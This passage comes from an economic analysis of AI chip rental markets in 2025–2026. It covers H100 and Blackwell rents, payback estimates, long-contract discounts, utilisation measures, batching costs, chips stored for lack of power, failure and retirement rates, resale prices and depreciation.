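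Supply also arrived more slowly. Memory prices rose several-fold in a year, and server makers raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of memory. Some operators delayed new data centres because the returns no longer looked high enough. AI labs renewed their H100 contracts instead of handing the chips back, some at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

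The shortage raised Blackwell rents too. Tunguz reported a rent of $4.08 an hour that spring, up 48% in two months. He also reported a 20% price increase at CoreWeave, which lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. SemiAnalysis concluded that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall. SemiAnalysis has some interest in a busy market because it helps AI labs find chips to rent and sells price data, but the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 was consistent with its forecast.

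By late November it was less clear where rents were heading. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX, which rents out AI chips, had cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 an hour to about $11, and that Anthropic had given some chips back. Yet H100 rents rose in the last week of the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200, a Blackwell chip, at $9.52 an hour on a benchmark of implied prices, and the newer B300 at $10.85. The surplus may be confined to a few large sellers, or it may not have reached the older chips yet. Either way, the 2026 recovery is a poor basis for assuming that rents will stay high for six years.

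### A payback of one year

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga estimate that a new AI data centre pays for itself in about a year. They needed the estimate to work out how much AI adds to US economic output. They looked at the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips and 36 ordinary processors.

| Item, per cabinet | Amount |
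|---|---|
| Cabinet of chips | $3.00m |
| Electrical systems | $0.53m |
| Cooling | $0.38m |
| Building | $0.24m |
| Land | $0.12m |
| Other | $0.24m |
| Total cost | about $4.5m |
| Yearly running cost, mostly electricity | $0.19m |
| Yearly rent at on-demand prices | $6.6m–10.1m |

The rents assume that every chip is rented for every hour of the year at the on-demand prices AWS, CoreWeave and Oracle charged in October 2025, which work out to between $10.50 and $16 per chip per hour. After running costs, the cabinet would earn back its price in five to eight months. The economists settled on roughly a year because this calculation leaves out staff overheads, software, idle time, broken chips and discounts on long contracts, though it also leaves out extra income from storage and networking.

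Idle time alone explains much of the gap. If customers paid for 70% of the hours at the lowest of the three prices, payback would take almost exactly one year. Discounts on long contracts are a much bigger problem for the estimate, because most capacity earns far less than the on-demand price. SemiAnalysis says that most chip rentals, by value, are under contract, and that AI labs usually sign for four or five years when they rent the largest clusters.

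Other estimates based on list prices also overstate returns. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of owning an A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, at about $0.79 an hour. That figure spreads the chip's price over three years of constant use and adds power and maintenance. Cloud companies charged $2.82 to $5.64 an hour for comparable chips, which suggests a margin of more than 70%, but the $0.79 leaves out the server, the network and staff. Another IntuitionLabs comparison finds that buying an H100 becomes cheaper than renting one after 18 to 24 months of continuous heavy use. The reference chip breaks even over the same period if customers pay for every hour at about $2.70 to $3.45.

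### Why long contracts pay less

In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion to build and used a revenue figure of $40 billion a year. That implies a payback of 15 months before running costs. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared his revenue figure with prices the builders had disclosed. The table shows those prices per megawatt, with rough conversions to rent per chip that assume 480 chips per megawatt, SemiAnalysis's ratio for large Blackwell clusters.

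| Seller and contract | Yearly rent per megawatt | Rent per chip-hour | Years of rent to cover $50m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40m | $9.50 | 1.3 |
| IREN, three years | over $20m | $4.75 | under 2.5 |
| Nscale, average of its long contracts | $13.45m | $3.20 | 3.7 |
| IREN to Microsoft, five years | $9.7m | $2.30 | 5.2 |

IREN and Nscale are neoclouds. Their contracts cover different chips and started at different times. Some count only the electricity that reaches the computers, while others may count the whole site's. The table is therefore a rough guide, but the rent falls by about three quarters from top to bottom, too much for those differences to explain.

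In the Bank of Italy estimate, a cabinet rented at the on-demand price pays for itself in eight months. At the $2.30 per chip-hour in Microsoft's contract, with the same costs, it would take about three and a half years, even if Microsoft paid for every hour.

Sellers accept less for longer contracts partly because they expect rents to fall. If rents drop by 18% a year, the owner of the reference chip would have to charge $3.36 in the first of five one-year contracts to earn as much as from a single five-year contract at $2.35. A seller that expected rents to rise would ask more for a longer contract. CoreWeave renewed some old A100s for three years at its usual one-year terms, which suggests that the discount for a long commitment can disappear during a shortage.

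Long contracts also save the seller money. One contract for 24,000 chips takes less sales work than dozens of small ones, and an AI lab that rents bare chips brings its own engineers and software. Lenders also charge less when a reliable customer has promised to pay. IREN's loans for the Microsoft contract cost about 7%, compared with 9% for capacity it rents to customers with weaker credit.

Some of the difference goes to the intermediary. Cape Fear Advisors cites an estimate by the bank HSBC that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million a year per megawatt, nearly twice what Microsoft pays IREN. HSBC attributes the gap to shorter contracts, a wider range of cloud services and many smaller customers. Microsoft therefore earns money from having customers as well as from owning chips.

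SemiAnalysis says most four- and five-year contracts lock in a return in the teens, and the reference chip, rented at a constant $2.35, earns about 16%. Microsoft's contract with IREN looks less generous. Microsoft pays $48.3 million per megawatt over five years, while IREN's data centre and chips cost $43 million to $45 million per megawatt, before electricity, staff and interest. The building, which is $14 million to $16 million of that cost, will outlast the contract. Whether IREN earns a good return depends on what it can charge for the building and the five-year-old chips then.

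## How fully must AI capacity be used to pay for itself?

The reference chip's 16% return depends on customers paying for 70% of its hours at $2.35 an hour. The return would be about 1% if they paid for half the hours and nearly 30% if they paid for 90%. Providers rarely publish this share, and several of the figures they do publish are also called utilisation.

### Four measures with one name

A company that owns AI chips can measure their use in several ways. It can count the chips that are powered on, or the capacity customers have contracted for, which sometimes includes capacity it hasn't built yet. It can calculate the share of available hours that customers pay for. Its engineers can also compare the number of calculations a chip performs with the most it could perform in the same time.

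| Case | Powered on | Under contract | Hours paid for | Calculating power in use | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a warehouse, promised to a customer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | Owner |
| Reserved by a start-up that no longer needs it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Customer |
| Reserved for training, with slow software | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | Customer |
| Rented by the hour on demand | 100% | 0% | 70% | 20% | Owner for unpaid hours, customer for slow software |
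| Used by its owner to sell tokens | 100% | – | – | 20% | Owner |

An owner that rents out AI capacity on a long contract loses nothing when the customer's software is slow, because the customer's job takes longer and its rent bill grows. A company that sells tokens bears the cost of both idle hours and slow software.

The "GPU utilisation" figure from the standard monitoring tool for Nvidia chips adds to the confusion because it measures whether a program is running on the chip, not how much of the chip the program uses. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), which covers a university cluster of A100s, describes a job that uses one of the chip's 108 processing units and still registers as 100%.

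### The break-even paid share

Nearly all the cost of an AI chip is fixed. An unsold hour saves the reference chip's owner 5 cents of electricity and loses $2.35 of rent. To recover its purchase price, the chip has to earn a share of that price each year, plus the cost of its space:

break-even paid share = (price ÷ years of life + yearly space) ÷ (8,760 × (rent − power))

With a six-year life, the numerator is $6,667 + $3,154 = $9,821. At $2.35 an hour, the denominator is 8,760 × $2.30 = $20,148, so the capacity breaks even when customers pay for 49% of the year's hours. With a four-year life, they must pay for 65%.

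These shares only return the $40,000 and exclude any return on capital. The last two columns add a 10% annual return.

| Rent per hour | Price back in six years | Price back in four years | 10% return over six years | 10% return over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.74 | 42% | 56% | 52% | 67% |
| $2.35 | 49% | 65% | 61% | 78% |
| $1.70 | 68% | 91% | 85% | impossible |

The rents are the mid-October 2026 transaction price that EconoTimes reported and the typical one-year contract prices in March 2026 and October 2025. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the rise in rent cut the paid share an owner needed to break even from 91% to 65%. These shares exclude staff and software. At a rent of $2.35 an hour, every $1,000 a year spent on staff and software raises the break-even share by five percentage points.

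An owner with idle chips can cut the rent to fill them. After a 10% cut from $2.35, the share of capacity that customers pay for has to rise from 70% to 78% to bring in the same revenue. The cut is worthwhile if only one owner makes it, but not if every owner does.

### Filling the hours

Ordinary cloud servers are easier to fill, partly because they have many small customers who are busy at different times. If 1,000 customers each rent ten of a provider's 10,000 AI chips, losing one customer lowers the paid share by 0.1 percentage points. If four customers rent 2,500 each, losing one lowers it by 25 points, and losing two lowers it to 50%, about break-even at $2.35 over six years. Take-or-pay contracts delay these losses until the contracts expire, provided the customers can keep paying.

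Cloud providers also sell spare servers cheaply but can take them back. AWS has done this since 2009. It offers discounts of up to 90% and gives two minutes' warning. Many ordinary computing jobs can continue after losing a machine. But a large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that exchange results at every step, so losing one machine stops the run until the software restarts from its last saved copy. Running a finished model is better suited to interruptible chips than training is, because most requests are short.

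Large jobs also need chips in the right places. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of the Chinese company Alibaba's production clusters, which had plenty of idle chips. The idle chips were scattered across machines, lacked enough ordinary processors beside them, sat too far apart on the network or belonged to users who had reserved them. A job that needs 64 closely connected chips is harder to place than a small virtual machine, which fits into almost any gap in a data centre.

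Public demand for AI models peaks daily. If a chatbot's busiest hour has twice the average demand and its provider keeps another 10% in reserve, the provider needs 2.2 times as many chips as average demand would occupy, so its chips are busy 45% of the time. At $2.35 per busy hour, that is too little to break even, even if the chips last six years. The provider can fill quiet hours with training or with requests that can wait, which OpenAI and Anthropic have sold at half price. Filling another 30% of hours with half-price requests would bring in about as much as filling 15% at full price, raising the provider to the equivalent of 60% use.

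### How much customers use

Ordinary cloud computing was profitable despite low processor use. *The Case for Energy-Proportional Computing* (Barroso and Hölzle, 2007) plotted the average processor use of more than 5,000 Google servers over six months. Most of the time, the servers ran at between 10% and 50% of their maximum. *Resource Central* (Cortez et al., 2017) covered virtual machines that Microsoft's Azure ran between November 2016 and February 2017. About 60% of them averaged less than 20% processor use, and customers paid for the idle time.

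Customers have much more reason to notice idle AI chips than idle ordinary cloud machines. A common AWS machine at 9.6 cents an hour costs about $840 a year if it runs all the time, while a server with eight H100s at $2.35 an hour each costs about $165,000.

Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) reported in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that training jobs on a group of Nvidia's large internal clusters averaged about 20% of the chips' peak calculating power over two weeks. They consider 35% to 50% healthy, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. A job running at 20% needs about twice as many chip-hours as the same job at 40%.

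The figure was available for only about a fifth of the workloads, and some of the reported values were wrong. The software for one job on 288 chips reported 54%, but the chips' built-in counters showed 26%. The software had overcounted the calculations its model required. Pedersen and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that requires nothing from the user. It multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplying units are working by the chip's current speed as a share of its top speed. A chip whose units work in half of all cycles, at 80% of top speed, scores 40%. Across 608 training jobs, the measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the figures reported by the jobs' own software.

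Companies outside the AI industry seem to do worse. 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026) reports three monthly surveys that the technology site VentureBeat ran from July to September 2026. The 385 respondents came from organisations with at least 100 employees, and some were consultants answering for a client. In total, 79% said their AI chips were idle at least half the time, and the monthly figure stayed between 77% and 81%. The article also says this group had average utilisation of 50% or less, which is a different measure, and the respondents gave estimates rather than measured figures. Even so, such consistent answers are hard to explain if most companies were using their chips well.

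Among the companies with idle chips, 70% planned to add, expand or replace an AI computing platform within a year. Some of them keep chips free for busy periods. Many had bought or reserved chips during the shortage for fear of missing out, then found that their staff preferred models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which companies can't run on those chips. Of the companies with idle chips that planned to buy, 90% were considering public clouds and model providers, and 8% private clusters. Demand may therefore move from companies' own chips to those of the large providers, which would raise the paid share of the providers' capacity.

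An owner renting out chips earns more from wasteful customers for a while, since a customer that needs twice as many chip-hours pays twice the rent. But that extra income is at risk if customers become more efficient. Nvidia's new measure revealed one group of training jobs that had become 2.5 times less efficient, and fixing a fault like that cuts the chip-hours needed for the same work by 60%. Customers may do more computing once it costs them less, but an owner can't be sure they will use all the hours they free up.

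### Output from a busy chip

When a company sells tokens, its income depends on how many tokens each chip produces as well as how many hours the chip is busy. To produce the next token of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. If the chip works on many requests at once, which is called batching, it reads the parameters once for the whole group.

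Batching has a limit because the chip also has to hold a processed copy of each request's text in memory, and because each user waits longer for every token as the batch grows. *Beyond Benchmarks* includes a test of WiNGPT-2.7, a medical model, on two A800 chips that together cost $1.58 an hour. The chips ran the same 2,993 requests at each setting.

| Requests at once | Time for all requests (seconds) | Tokens per second for each user | Cost of the chips |
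|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,387 | 31.0 | $0.61 |
| 16 | 830 | 26.0 | $0.36 |
| 32 | 562 | 19.9 | $0.25 |
| 48 | 461 | 15.6 | $0.20 |
| 128 | 378 | 7.2 | $0.17 |

The chips were running throughout, yet the same work cost more than three times as much at 8 requests as at 128. The test treated 20 tokens a second as the slowest acceptable speed, which ruled out everything above 16 requests and more than doubled the cost of the work.

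Requests also differ far more than in ordinary cloud services. One person asks a short question, while another attaches a whole software project. St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026), in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, studied Microsoft's production traffic in one region during one peak hour. When the system assigned requests to chips in simple rotation, short ones queued behind long ones. The median wait for a first token was nearly six times what it would have been without interference, and the slowest 5% of requests waited at least 53 times as long. Adding machines, the usual remedy for slow service, would have helped few requests and left many chips underused.

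Sorting requests by length works better. Microsoft sent short, medium and long requests to separate groups of chips, a practice called isolation. The group serving short requests could then handle batches 14 times larger than the group serving long ones, and the whole system needed about half as many chips. A provider has to own enough chips for its peak hour, so needing fewer at the peak means buying fewer. The sample was small, covering one region for one hour, and the saving will depend on the mix of requests.

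Short requests made up over 70% of Microsoft's traffic but used less than 20% of the chips, while long ones made up less than 9% and used over 60%. A long request cost about 26 times as much to serve as a short one. If traffic grew by 10%, Microsoft would need about 3% more chips if all the growth came from short requests, and 72% more if it all came from long ones. A provider that charged the same price for every request could keep its chips fully used and still lose money.

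Isolation can also waste capacity. If a provider divides its chips into too many groups, some wait for the right kind of request while others are overloaded. St. Amant and colleagues do not establish how much capacity this wastes in practice. Large providers are less affected because they have enough traffic to keep several groups busy.

Suppose tokens from the reference chip sell for 50 cents per million. To earn its six-year break-even rent of $1.65 an hour, the chip has to produce 3.3 million tokens in each busy hour, or about 920 a second, and be busy for 70% of the year. If poor batching halves that output, the chip would earn only about $3,600 a year after power and space, even if it sold tokens in every hour of the year. It needs $6,667 a year to break even.

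### Chips waiting for electricity

Some of the chips that companies bought in 2026 earned nothing because there wasn't enough electricity to run them. 华尔街见闻, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon was keeping cabinets of Nvidia's GB300 chips in intermediate warehouses because the intended data centres had room for more cabinets but not enough power. Amazon expected about $5 billion of the cabinets in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes the same problem in English.

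Amazon used to pay for equipment after installing it, so suppliers carried the cost of delays. It now takes ownership before the cabinets reach the data centre, to secure chips that rivals might otherwise buy. An Amazon spokesperson said that storing hardware near a site until power is ready is good practice, which may be true if the wait is short.

If a six-month wait only delays the start of the reference chip's earning life, it costs the owner about $2,000, which is what $40,000 would have earned elsewhere in that time at 10% a year. If newer chips end its earning life on the same date anyway, the owner loses six months of income, about $5,500. A full year's wait would raise the break-even paid share at $2.35 from 49% to 55% with a six-year life, and from 65% to 82% with a four-year life.

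These losses explain why companies will pay a great deal for electricity that arrives early. Doubling the reference chip's power cost would add about $1,840 over six years, which the chip earns in two months. Newkirk and colleagues found that solar panels with batteries on a direct-current network were rarely the cheapest source of electricity for an American AI data centre. Once they counted the value of the computing lost while waiting for power, this became the cheapest option they modelled in 85% of locations, or 55% if gas plants arrived sooner. In some regions a grid connection takes more than five years, and gas turbine makers quote waits of four to seven years.

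Nobody outside the companies knows how many chips are in storage. Zitron (2026), a persistent critic of the AI industry, believes in *Where're All The AI Chips?* that most of the chips bought for AI data centres are in storage, and argues that nearly all of Nvidia's growth comes from chips that buyers will take years to install. The best evidence concerns Microsoft. Zitron and the Guardian reported that it had about 2.2 million AI chips, and Bloomberg reported that only about 2 of its 12 gigawatts of capacity centred on such chips. But those figures count running capacity, so estimating how many chips were in storage would also require knowing how many Microsoft had bought. Zitron could not confirm that the 2.2 million included chips set aside for OpenAI. The claim that most chips are in storage is therefore a guess, though Amazon's documents make a large backlog plausible.

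Forecasts of how quickly data centres will open also disagree. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported that as much as half of that year's planned capacity could be late. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, attributed delays to slow permits and shortages of equipment and labour. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, think these worries are exaggerated. They count more than 24 gigawatts in advanced construction for delivery in 2027, most of it more than half finished, and suggest the shortage could move from buildings to chips. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells the data behind the forecast, but a count of sites under construction is better evidence for 2027 than an extrapolation from 2026 delays.

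If they are right, the chips now in warehouses will start earning revenue, and so will many new ones. Leaving chips uninstalled keeps supply short and supports rents today, but bringing them all into service at once will push rents down.

### Sold-out capacity

Amazon reported a capacity shortage throughout 2026. In July, Jassy told investors that AWS would not have enough capacity to meet demand that year and that he expected the same in 2027 (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*). In October he said that AWS had sold out its capacity for 2026, most of 2027 and a good part of 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Amazon reserves some capacity for on-demand customers and for Bedrock. On that month's earnings call, Jassy said that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers took them almost as fast, 华尔街见闻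 reports. That is roughly 2.25 million chips a year.

A chief executive defending $220 billion of spending has good reason to stress demand, so rental prices are better evidence of a shortage. An index of on-demand B200 rentals outside the hyperscalers reached $6.01 in mid-October, up 40% from January, and a Goldman Sachs trader noted that even old A100s still rented at respectable prices.

The shortage helps owners whose chips are already running, because a sold-out chip earns money nearly every hour. Owners can still lose money if the contract price is too low. At $1.50 an hour, the bottom of the range for one-year H100 contracts in January 2026, a chip rented for every hour of the year would earn about $9,550 after power and space. Over four years that comes to $38,200, which is less than the chip cost.

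A sold-out market also doesn't mean that customers are using what they have reserved. Buyers who fear a shortage reserve more than they need, as the companies in VentureBeat's surveys appear to have done, and this makes the shortage worse. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers describe AI start-ups quietly trying to pass on servers they had committed to. The servers' owner still collects rent under the contract, but it now competes for new business with its own customers, who may accept low prices to cut their losses. When buyers stop worrying about shortages, they reserve less and release what they were holding, so a sold-out market can quickly turn into a surplus. The unsold Nvidia servers that The Information reported in late November may be an early sign of this.

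Selling every hour for two years still recovers much of a chip's cost. At $2.35 an hour, the reference chip earns back about $34,000 of its $40,000 cost in that time, leaving little risk that its owner won't recover the rest. At $1.70, it earns back $22,600. To recover the rest, its owner then needs customers to pay for 52% of the hours if the chip keeps earning for another four years, or 82% if it lasts only two more.

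## How long does an AI chip stay useful?

An owner who has earned back $22,600 of a chip's $40,000 price after two years needs it to earn another $17,400 to recover the full price. The chip may break, Nvidia may stop writing software for it, or cloud providers may stop offering it. Even a working, supported chip can eventually earn less than it costs to run. People often use evidence of one of these problems to argue about another, for instance by citing errors in a training run to show that chips quickly lose their value.

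### Breakdowns

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications, at the University of Illinois, runs a computer called Delta for university researchers. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted 14,821 serious errors on Delta's 448 A100s over 895 days, during which the centre replaced four of the chips. It also replaced two of Delta's 608 H100s in 146 days. The annual replacement rates were about 0.4% for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s, although the H100 rate is based on only two replacements and could easily be several times too high or too low. Delta's chips were busy only 40% to 50% of the time, probably less than they would be at an AI lab.

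Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit supercomputer had 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) examines memory errors that the chips could detect but not correct. Only 112 chips had such an error between January 2020 and May 2022, and the monthly count did not rise as the machine aged. Oak Ridge removed 11 of the 33 chips that had more than one such error. The study covers only memory, so it gives no overall replacement rate.

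An older Oak Ridge machine, Titan, did much worse. Its chips began failing in 2016, four years after it opened, because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses data on 19,319 Titan chips, 22% of which had at least one serious failure. A fault like this can take years to appear, so chips that are reliable for three years may still fail in the next three.

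The most alarming figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Lockwood lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. Of the 419 unplanned interruptions, faulty chips caused 148, the chips' memory caused 72 and software bugs caused 54. A report that TrendForce summarised treated the 220 interruptions from faulty chips and memory as 220 lost chips. That would be 1.3% of the chips in 54 days, or 9% a year and 27% over three years.

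Meta counted stoppages, though, not replacements. An error on one chip can stop the whole run, but the same chip can often continue afterwards. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 chips, restarting resolved 73%. Other faults need only a reset. On Delta, there were about 3,700 serious errors for every A100 that the centre replaced. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) points out that even a server removed from a cluster may not be broken, because operators also remove machines that are slow or that they only suspect are faulty.

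Some operators report high failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month on IBM's AI systems, many of which the vendor had to repair. The figure probably includes failures of parts other than the chips, but a server earns nothing while it waits for repair.

If 9% of reference chips failed every year and nobody replaced them, an investor's 16% return at a constant $2.35 an hour would fall to about 7.5%. At the failure rate of Delta's H100s, it would still be about 15%. Tom's Hardware reported a more pessimistic estimate, that chips in heavy use last one to three years, from an unnamed person described as an Alphabet engineer. It could not verify the person's identity, and the supercomputer records do not come close to supporting the claim.

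### Retirement from the cloud

Working chips can lose their place in a data centre. Microsoft's Azure has retired machines built around three generations of Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Introduced by Nvidia | First rented out by Azure | Retired by Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 2016 | September 2023 |
| P100 | 2016 | 2017 | September 2023 |
| V100 | 2017 | 2018 | September 2025 |

Azure therefore offered each type for roughly six to seven and a half years. Individual chips were probably used for less time, since a cloud provider keeps buying a popular model after launch. A V100 that Azure installed in 2020 would have been only five years old when Azure retired the machines.

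Nvidia's software support ended at about the same time. Most AI programs use its CUDA software to run on its chips. Version 12, released in late 2022, dropped the K80, and version 13 dropped the P100 and V100 in August 2025. Their owners can still use older versions, but new AI software increasingly expects newer ones. A large company with its own engineers can work around this more easily than a small one.

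### When to switch a chip off

Since the owner has already spent the purchase price, only running costs matter here. If electricity and space are easy to get, the chip should keep running as long as

paid hours × (rent − power) > space

The reference chip's power and space cost 56 cents per paid hour, so that is its switch-off rent. An owner who must pay for the space anyway, and has no other use for it, should keep running the chip at even lower rents.

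Suppose the rent starts at $2.35 and falls by 18% a year. The rent is 59 cents in the eighth year and 48 cents in the ninth, so the owner should switch the chip off after eight years. By then the chip has brought in about $36,000 after power and space, which is $4,000 less than it cost, so the owner has lost money despite the chip's long useful life.

The calculation changes if the owner cannot get more electricity, because old chips then use power that new ones could use. Suppose a site has the power and space for either two reference chips or one Blackwell chip, which costs $75,000. The Blackwell chip would have to bring in about $17,200 a year after power and space costs, for six years, to earn 10% a year. If it is rented 70% of the time at $4.75 an hour, the rate implied by IREN's three-year contracts, it brings in $22,200 a year after those costs. The owner therefore gains $5,000 a year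 by using the electricity for the Blackwell chip, or $2,500 for each old chip removed.

An owner should therefore keep each reference chip only if it earns more than $2,500 a year, which requires a rent of at least 97 cents an hour. If the new chip rents for $6.01, the on-demand B200 price in mid-October 2026, the old chips need about $1.60. If the new chip's price also fell to $50,000, they would need about $2.07. H100s rented for about $2.74 in October, so replacing them did not make sense even for an owner short of power. The decision would have been much closer if H100 rents had fallen to their level of a year earlier.

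### Resale prices

Used chips lose most of their value within six to eight years. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected prices from eBay listings up to March 2026. The V100 launched at $10,000 and was selling for about $60, a fall of more than 99%. The 40-gigabyte A100 had fallen 84%, from $12,000 to $1,900. Both chips lost value faster as they got older.

The A100's resale price is low relative to its rent. At $1.35 an hour, the lowest October price that Mills listed, an A100 with the reference chip's running costs would earn about $4,800 a year after those costs, more than twice its resale price. This is partly because a buyer on eBay gets a chip without a server, a fast network or customers, so resale prices understate what a chip is worth to a company that already has it installed and rented out. The resale price also depends heavily on the version of the chip. Cao and colleagues list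 an A100 at $5,800 elsewhere, probably the 80-gigabyte version, which can hold larger AI models.

They do limit what an owner can expect from selling. If the reference chip kept 16% of its price, as the smaller A100 did, the owner would get $6,400 after six years. At a required return of 10%, that is worth about $3,600 on the day of purchase.

To test whether very cheap chips could still be useful, Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 V100s entirely from second-hand parts and ran it for a year. It cost $32,000 in 2024, about the price of one new H100. Each V100 was too small for a large AI model, so they wrote software to split a model across as many as 80 chips, each handling one layer. This worked, but the old chips used much more electricity per token. As the switch-off rule implies, the cluster therefore made financial sense only where power was cheap, even though the chips had cost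 very little to buy.

### The case for about three years

Chris Brightman of Research Affiliates, an investment firm, argues that AI chips lose their economic value in about three years, long before they wear out. According to Brightman, as reported in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026), an H100 chip made a profit of $36,000 in its second year and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth. Large cloud companies are short of power, and each new generation of chips does much more computing with the same electricity, so they have to keep replacing their equipment.

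His definition of economic life is stricter than the switch-off rule. He counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, a year's share of the purchase price and the cost of capital. That is a reasonable test of whether the purchase was good, but not of when to stop using the chip. If the fourth-year loss of $4,400 includes a sixth of a $40,000 price, or $6,667, the chip still brings in over $2,200 more than it costs to run, so its owner would be worse off switching it off.

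The second-year profit of $36,000 is also unusually high. The owner of the reference chip would need to charge about $7.50 an hour, or $5.30 if customers paid for every hour, to earn that much after paying for power, space and a sixth of the chip's price. That is close to the 2023 peak, and starting from the peak makes the later decline look much steeper than it was for owners with one-year contracts.

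Brightman's test can be applied to the reference chip, bought in spring 2023 and rented out on one-year contracts. This means subtracting a sixth of the chip's price, and a 10% return on the part of the price not yet depreciated, from each year's cash.

| Year | Cash after power and space | Share of the price | Cost of capital | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (from spring 2025) | $8,500 | $6,700 | $2,700 | −$800 |
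| Fourth (from spring 2026) | $11,300 | $6,700 | $2,000 | $2,600 |

The chip fails the test in its third year but passes in its fourth because rents recovered. An obsolete chip cannot become useful again a year later, so a single year's result reflects the rental market more than the chip's useful life.

Brightman also says that only about a third of the companies' spending goes on expansion. By the estimates he uses, AI spending was $250 billion in 2024 and $650 billion in 2026. The other two thirds of the 2026 figure is about $430 billion. Even if everything the companies bought in 2024, buildings included, had become worthless within two years, replacing it would have cost much less than that. Most of the spending must therefore be expansion, though the companies may need some of it just to keep up with each other.

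Scarce power is his best argument, but removing old chips does not always let a data center install new ones. The newest cabinets need much more power and cooling than many older buildings can supply. Amazon was storing GB300 cabinets in 2026 because it lacked the power to run them, yet its cloud chief had said in February that AWS had never retired an A100 server.

### The case for six years or more

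Goedecke cites the statement about A100s, among others, to argue that AI chips last longer than many people fear. Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, running at "100% utilization". Summit's V100s ran from 2018 to 2024. Jassy puts the useful life of AWS's chips and servers at five to six years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an analyst's similar view that old chips stay in use and lose value more slowly than critics expect.

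Companies can extend a chip's life by moving it to easier work. A chip that is too slow to train the latest model can run a smaller one, process requests that are not urgent, or sort search results. An analysis on SiliconANGLE estimates that this makes a chip's useful life two to three times as long.

None of this shows how much the old chips earn. Google does not publish how many TPUs of the same age it has thrown away, and it can keep supporting them because it writes the software itself. Oak Ridge does not run its computers for profit. AWS had offered A100s for little more than five years when its executive spoke, so none had reached six. Rental prices are better evidence. In October 2026, six years after the A100 came out, customers were still paying about $1.35 an hour to rent one, well above 56 cents.

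But October 2026 was a sellers' market, and customers who cannot get an H100 will settle for an A100. The A100 also had longer to earn money before a better chip arrived. Nvidia used to introduce a new generation about every two years and now does so almost every year, so an H100 will face more competitors by the time it is six years old than the A100 did. Six years is a reasonable estimate of how long most chips will be worth running, but it is much less safe to assume that they will earn as much in the last two years as in the first two.

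### Meta's fleet

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026), Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia University, tries to estimate the age of Meta's chips by reconstructing its fleet from public data. He considered Meta the easiest case because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals and does not rent computing power to other companies. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet so that others could change them. His estimate helps in judging whether Meta's accounting life for servers, which The Stack gives as five and a half years, is realistic.

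Rajgopal argues that finding old chips still in use would not settle whether Meta's accounts are right or whether its spending is worthwhile. The accounts depend on Meta spreading the chips' cost over the right number of years, while the spending is worthwhile only if the chips earn more than the cost of the capital used to buy them. He treats the amount Meta must spend just to keep its competitive position as a separate matter, because a company may need new chips while its old ones are still useful.

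If the reference chip's rent falls by 18% a year, the chip is worth running for eight years, so an accounting life of six years is not too long, but the owner loses money. If the chip instead rents for $4 an hour for three years and then becomes worthless, it is an excellent investment, earning about 27% a year, even though spreading its cost over six years would overstate profit in each of the first three and leave half the price to write off at the end of the third.

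Outsiders can compare the age of a cloud provider's chips with the rent they bring in. Meta, however, uses its chips mostly to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and they earn money together with its software, data and staff. Rajgopal points out that such a chip may be worth far more inside the business than any buyer would pay for it, and that only Meta's managers can estimate the difference.

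## How do depreciation schedules change reported profit?

Companies have to estimate how long their servers will last. They usually charge an equal share of the purchase price against profit each year over that period, a method called straight-line depreciation. At $2.35 an hour, the reference chip brings in $14,410 of rent in its first year, which leaves $10,950 of cash after power and space. Its reported profit depends on the accounting life its owner picks.

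| Accounting life | Yearly depreciation | First-year operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
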